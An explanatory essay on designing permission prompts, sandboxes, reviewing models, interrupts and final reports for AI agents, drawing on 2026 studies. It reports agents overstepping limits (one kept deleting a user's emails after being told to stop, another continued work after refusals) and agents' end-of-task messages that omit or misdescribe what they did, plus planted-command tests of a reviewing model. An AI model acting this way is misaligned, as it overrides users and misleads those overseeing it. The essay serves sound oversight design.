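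Most products combine several of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 accepted written policies. According to the paper, session approvals tend only to widen what the agent can do, because each "always allow" adds a permission and nothing removes it. Such approvals are common. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched the checks off or chosen "don't ask again" for typed system commands.

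A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, rather than relying on the user to check each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code that confines changes to the current folder and limits internet access to approved sites. The agent can work within those limits without asking, and the user gets a prompt if it requests to go beyond them. The sandbox cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but this doesn't show how much harm it prevents.

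A boundary around the tenant's folder would keep the agent away from her tax records but would not protect the photos. In 42% of the reported cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how far the damage extended, it reached outside the project folder. In the rest, it stayed inside the folder, where a sandbox usually lets the agent act freely. The email has to leave the sandbox, so the tenant would still get a prompt before it is sent, which is sensible because she can't take it back.

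Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The proposed systems were mostly designed for one or more of three goals: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents were generally better at this.

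The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to rely on a reviewing model that users could barely see or control. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. In the desktop agent Claude Cowork, old sessions kept their access to a folder, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it permanently within the app. These faults may since have been fixed, but they show why a permission screen should list what the agent can currently do as well as what the user once selected.

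### Prompts per hour

An invented workload of 50 agent changes an hour shows roughly what the designs demand of users. One interface asks about each change with an ordinary prompt. The other uses a sandbox to remove 84% of the prompts, explains the consequences in the rest, and displays all the changes for review at the end. The times per prompt are medians from an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The four minutes for the final review are a guess.

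| | Prompt for every change | Sandbox and final review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per hour | 50 | 50 × 0.16 = 8 |
| Average gap between prompts | 72 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| Reading time per prompt | 16.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Time spent on prompts | 13.6 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Final review | None | 4 minutes |
| Total | 13.6 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

The sandbox saves about five minutes an hour and, probably more important, leaves stretches long enough to do something else. But this assumes that people read the prompts. Someone who clicks "approve" after two seconds gets through all 50 in under two minutes, so the first interface is quicker for people who have stopped reading them.

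### Rules that people write themselves

Rules might help, since the tenant could decide once that the agent may move files but never open her bank statements. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of emails, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

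One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Average | Approval per action | Automated review, then approval | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
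| Prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but did not clearly save time.

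Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for during the day, when they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. Every private-data action in the simulated day was unrequested, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked anything they had requested. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, though they couldn't have known this when they set the rule.

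It is harder to explain why they approved so many of the actions that came back to them. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected, much as answering an assistant's questions made people check its answers less. Yan did not test this, and the prompts in this group covered only actions people had left at "ask". Some of the extra approvals may not be mistakes. At least 84% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. People were much more evenly divided on letting it buy $12 of travel insurance.

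The design also needs software that can sort actions into the right categories. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. Participants worked with categories that Yan had checked beforehand, so their results don't include these errors, which would add to any other problems in a real product.

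### Letting a model review the actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes automated review as a middle ground between constant approval prompts, a sandbox that needs configuring for each new capability, and no checks at all. A second model reviews each action before it runs. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes its usual prompts. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's request. In August, Anthropic made this kind of check the default for Claude Code on most of its subscriptions, and in October announced the same default for most Claude apps.

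In the experiment with planted commands, the reviewing model blocked 89% of the planted commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that it had let through, so adding their judgement to the model's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is strong evidence against routine approval prompts as a safeguard, at least for plainly dangerous commands. The experiment did not measure how often the model blocks harmless commands, because it included none.

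Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those sessions, 6.3% of the ones with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the ones with automated review. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own settings, so the sessions may have differed in other ways, and because the company was assessing a feature it wanted to make standard.

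The case for keeping people involved is that, as Wang and colleagues argue, some decisions depend on facts missing from the request, which no model can supply however capable it is. A reviewing model might correctly judge that emailing photos of a flat to its landlord is safe and relevant, but it can't know that the tenant would rather he didn't see her medicine on the bathroom shelf. Yan's participants disagreed about the insurance, so any fixed answer would have been wrong for many of them.

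These arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of mistake. A model does not tire, so it is better placed than the user to notice a destructive command, but only the user can say what she wants. An interface could use software to catch destructive commands and limit its few questions to what the user wants.

### Showing what an action will do

Those few questions still have to give the user enough information to answer them. Suppose the agent copies figures from the tenant's bank statement into the report, then asks permission to send "report.pdf" to her landlord. The file name is ordinary and she chose the recipient. She can't tell from the prompt that sending the file would break her instruction about finances, because the agent copied the figures several steps earlier.

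Hossain and colleagues studied requests of this kind, along with simpler ones in which the requested action was itself forbidden. They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each group of 20 saw one of four prompts:

- an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action
- a prompt that added exact details, such as the file and the recipient
- a prompt that also quoted the user's original instructions and listed every earlier step in order
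- a "consequence" prompt with the same facts as the list, but with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated in a sentence or two

| | Ordinary | Exact details | Full list | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

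Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. When the same facts were arranged around the consequence, unsafe approvals were a further 7.9 points lower after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. People did decide about five seconds faster with it. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

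In real use, unsafe requests rarely make up half of the total. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did here, replacing the ordinary prompt with the consequence prompt would prevent about 0.3 unsafe approvals per 100 requests and cause about six more refusals of legitimate ones. People would presumably become less suspicious if most requests were harmless, which would reduce the refusals and probably the benefit too. So a detailed prompt makes most sense for the small number of actions that could do serious harm.

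The explanation also has to be right. Participants always saw accurate statements, but the software behind them, which traces where a file's contents came from, detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. For the other 13, a person would have had no reliable statement of the consequence and might have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

An interface can often preview the result of changes to files. Before deleting anything, it could show each of the 14 supposed duplicates beside the photo it was matched to. The tenant could then see that two photos show different damp patches far more easily than she could work it out from file names. Previews fit what people already do, since 73.9% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand.

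Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts say whether an action can be undone and, if so, how. "Move 112 photos" could carry the label "you can undo this", and "email the report" the label "you can't undo this". Nobody in these studies measured whether such labels improve decisions, but the information is clearly relevant. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell how reversible the damage was, 40% of it was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to reverse. The label has to describe what will actually happen, because "deleting" a photo can mean moving it to the recycle bin, which can be undone, or erasing it, which can't.

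### Following the work and stepping in

A progress display lets the tenant decide whether to leave the agent alone once it has started. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found three common forms of display in the nine agents they tried. Some listed each step with a matching screenshot, some overlaid the agent's activity on the screenshot with a slider for going back, and some offered only a recording. All of them record what has happened, but none shows the user when it is worth checking. A count such as "Sorting photos, 60 of 112" rises just as steadily if every photo is going into the wrong folder.

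Showing more detail about an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when the interface listed and summarised the steps. A redesigned display organised the steps around the task's requirements, so that users could go from a requirement to the relevant evidence. The display took some learning, and it made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The paper suggests that this may be partly because the display could put a green tick beside a requirement that the agent hadn't met. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much to read.

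Alternatively, the agent can stop at chosen points and ask whether its work so far is right. Zhou and colleagues calculated where to put these stops by weighing the time each check takes against the work wasted when a mistake is found late. In an invented example, a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent goes wrong at step 5. If the user finds the mistake at the end, the agent repeats 26 steps, which takes 8 minutes 40 seconds. With a check after step 10, it repeats only six steps, which takes two minutes. If checks after steps 10 and 20 take half a minute each, they save time overall when such a mistake happens in more than about 15% of tasks.

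In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks with intermediate checks took 13.5% less time on average. But the right number of checks depends on how often the agent fails. Zhou and colleagues designed theirs around agents that often failed long tasks, and a more reliable agent should stop for checks less often. For the tenant, a natural place for a check is after the agent has chosen the duplicates and before it deletes them.

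Users also need to be able to interrupt an agent. Salerno and colleagues report that 69.2% of their respondents said they interrupted an agent while it was working, to stop or redirect it. Yan describes an incident in which an AI safety researcher's agent began deleting emails from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. A typed "stop" depends on the model to interpret and follow it, but a stop button can make the surrounding software block any further actions, regardless of the model's output. Once the agent has stopped, the interface should list the steps it completed, so that the user isn't confused by, for example, a half-sorted folder.

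A refusal can also be unclear. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. If the tenant refuses to let the agent open "statement_march.pdf", she may object to only that file or to any use of her bank records. Salerno and colleagues recommend that interfaces distinguish the two. Separate buttons for "not this file" and "nothing about my bank account" would do this.

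### The final report and the undo button

When an agent finishes, it writes a message about what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the software's record of actions in more than 5,000 coding sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one action in eleven. This share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so users can't treat the share as a warning sign.

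Some omissions are appropriate in a summary, since nobody wants to read about every file an agent opened. The method also overcounts omissions because it matches each statement to at most one action, so "I moved 112 photos" would count as mentioning one move and omitting 111. The other main finding is more troubling. The further the agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its message resembled the plan rather than the actions, although messages did not generally resemble the plan more closely. A user who relies on the message is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent has done something unexpected. How often the messages contained false statements remains unknown, because the model that judged them found 66 of 99 claims to be supported, while a human reader found only 36.

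The surrounding software can avoid this problem by building the result screen from its own record, such as "112 files moved, 14 deleted, one email sent". Users could click to see the file names and the email's recipient, and the agent's message could appear above the record as commentary. Of the practitioners, 57.9% wanted a lasting log of this kind.

Zhong and colleagues' prototype, YoloFS, combines such a record with undo. It keeps all of an agent's file changes separate from the originals until the user accepts or discards them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so that the agent can undo a command that did something unexpected. The researchers tried it on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as a normal part of the task, but the user could still have rejected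 the changes.

No people took part in that test, so it doesn't show whether a user would have rejected them. One of the three commands deleted a source folder after copying it elsewhere, and someone skimming a long list of changes might also take that for normal. The prototype did reduce interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 responses from the user with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex, which used a sandbox, also needed 0.4.

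Holding back changes works for files because nobody else depends on them yet. Sending an email, making a payment or posting publicly can't be undone in the same way, and neither can reading a private document. For actions that can still be cancelled, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can intervene. A 30-second delay before sending would help the tenant if she were watching, but people use agents partly so that they don't have to watch. The agent could instead leave the finished email in her drafts. She would then read the report before her landlord did, and notice the line about her bank balance in time to delete it.
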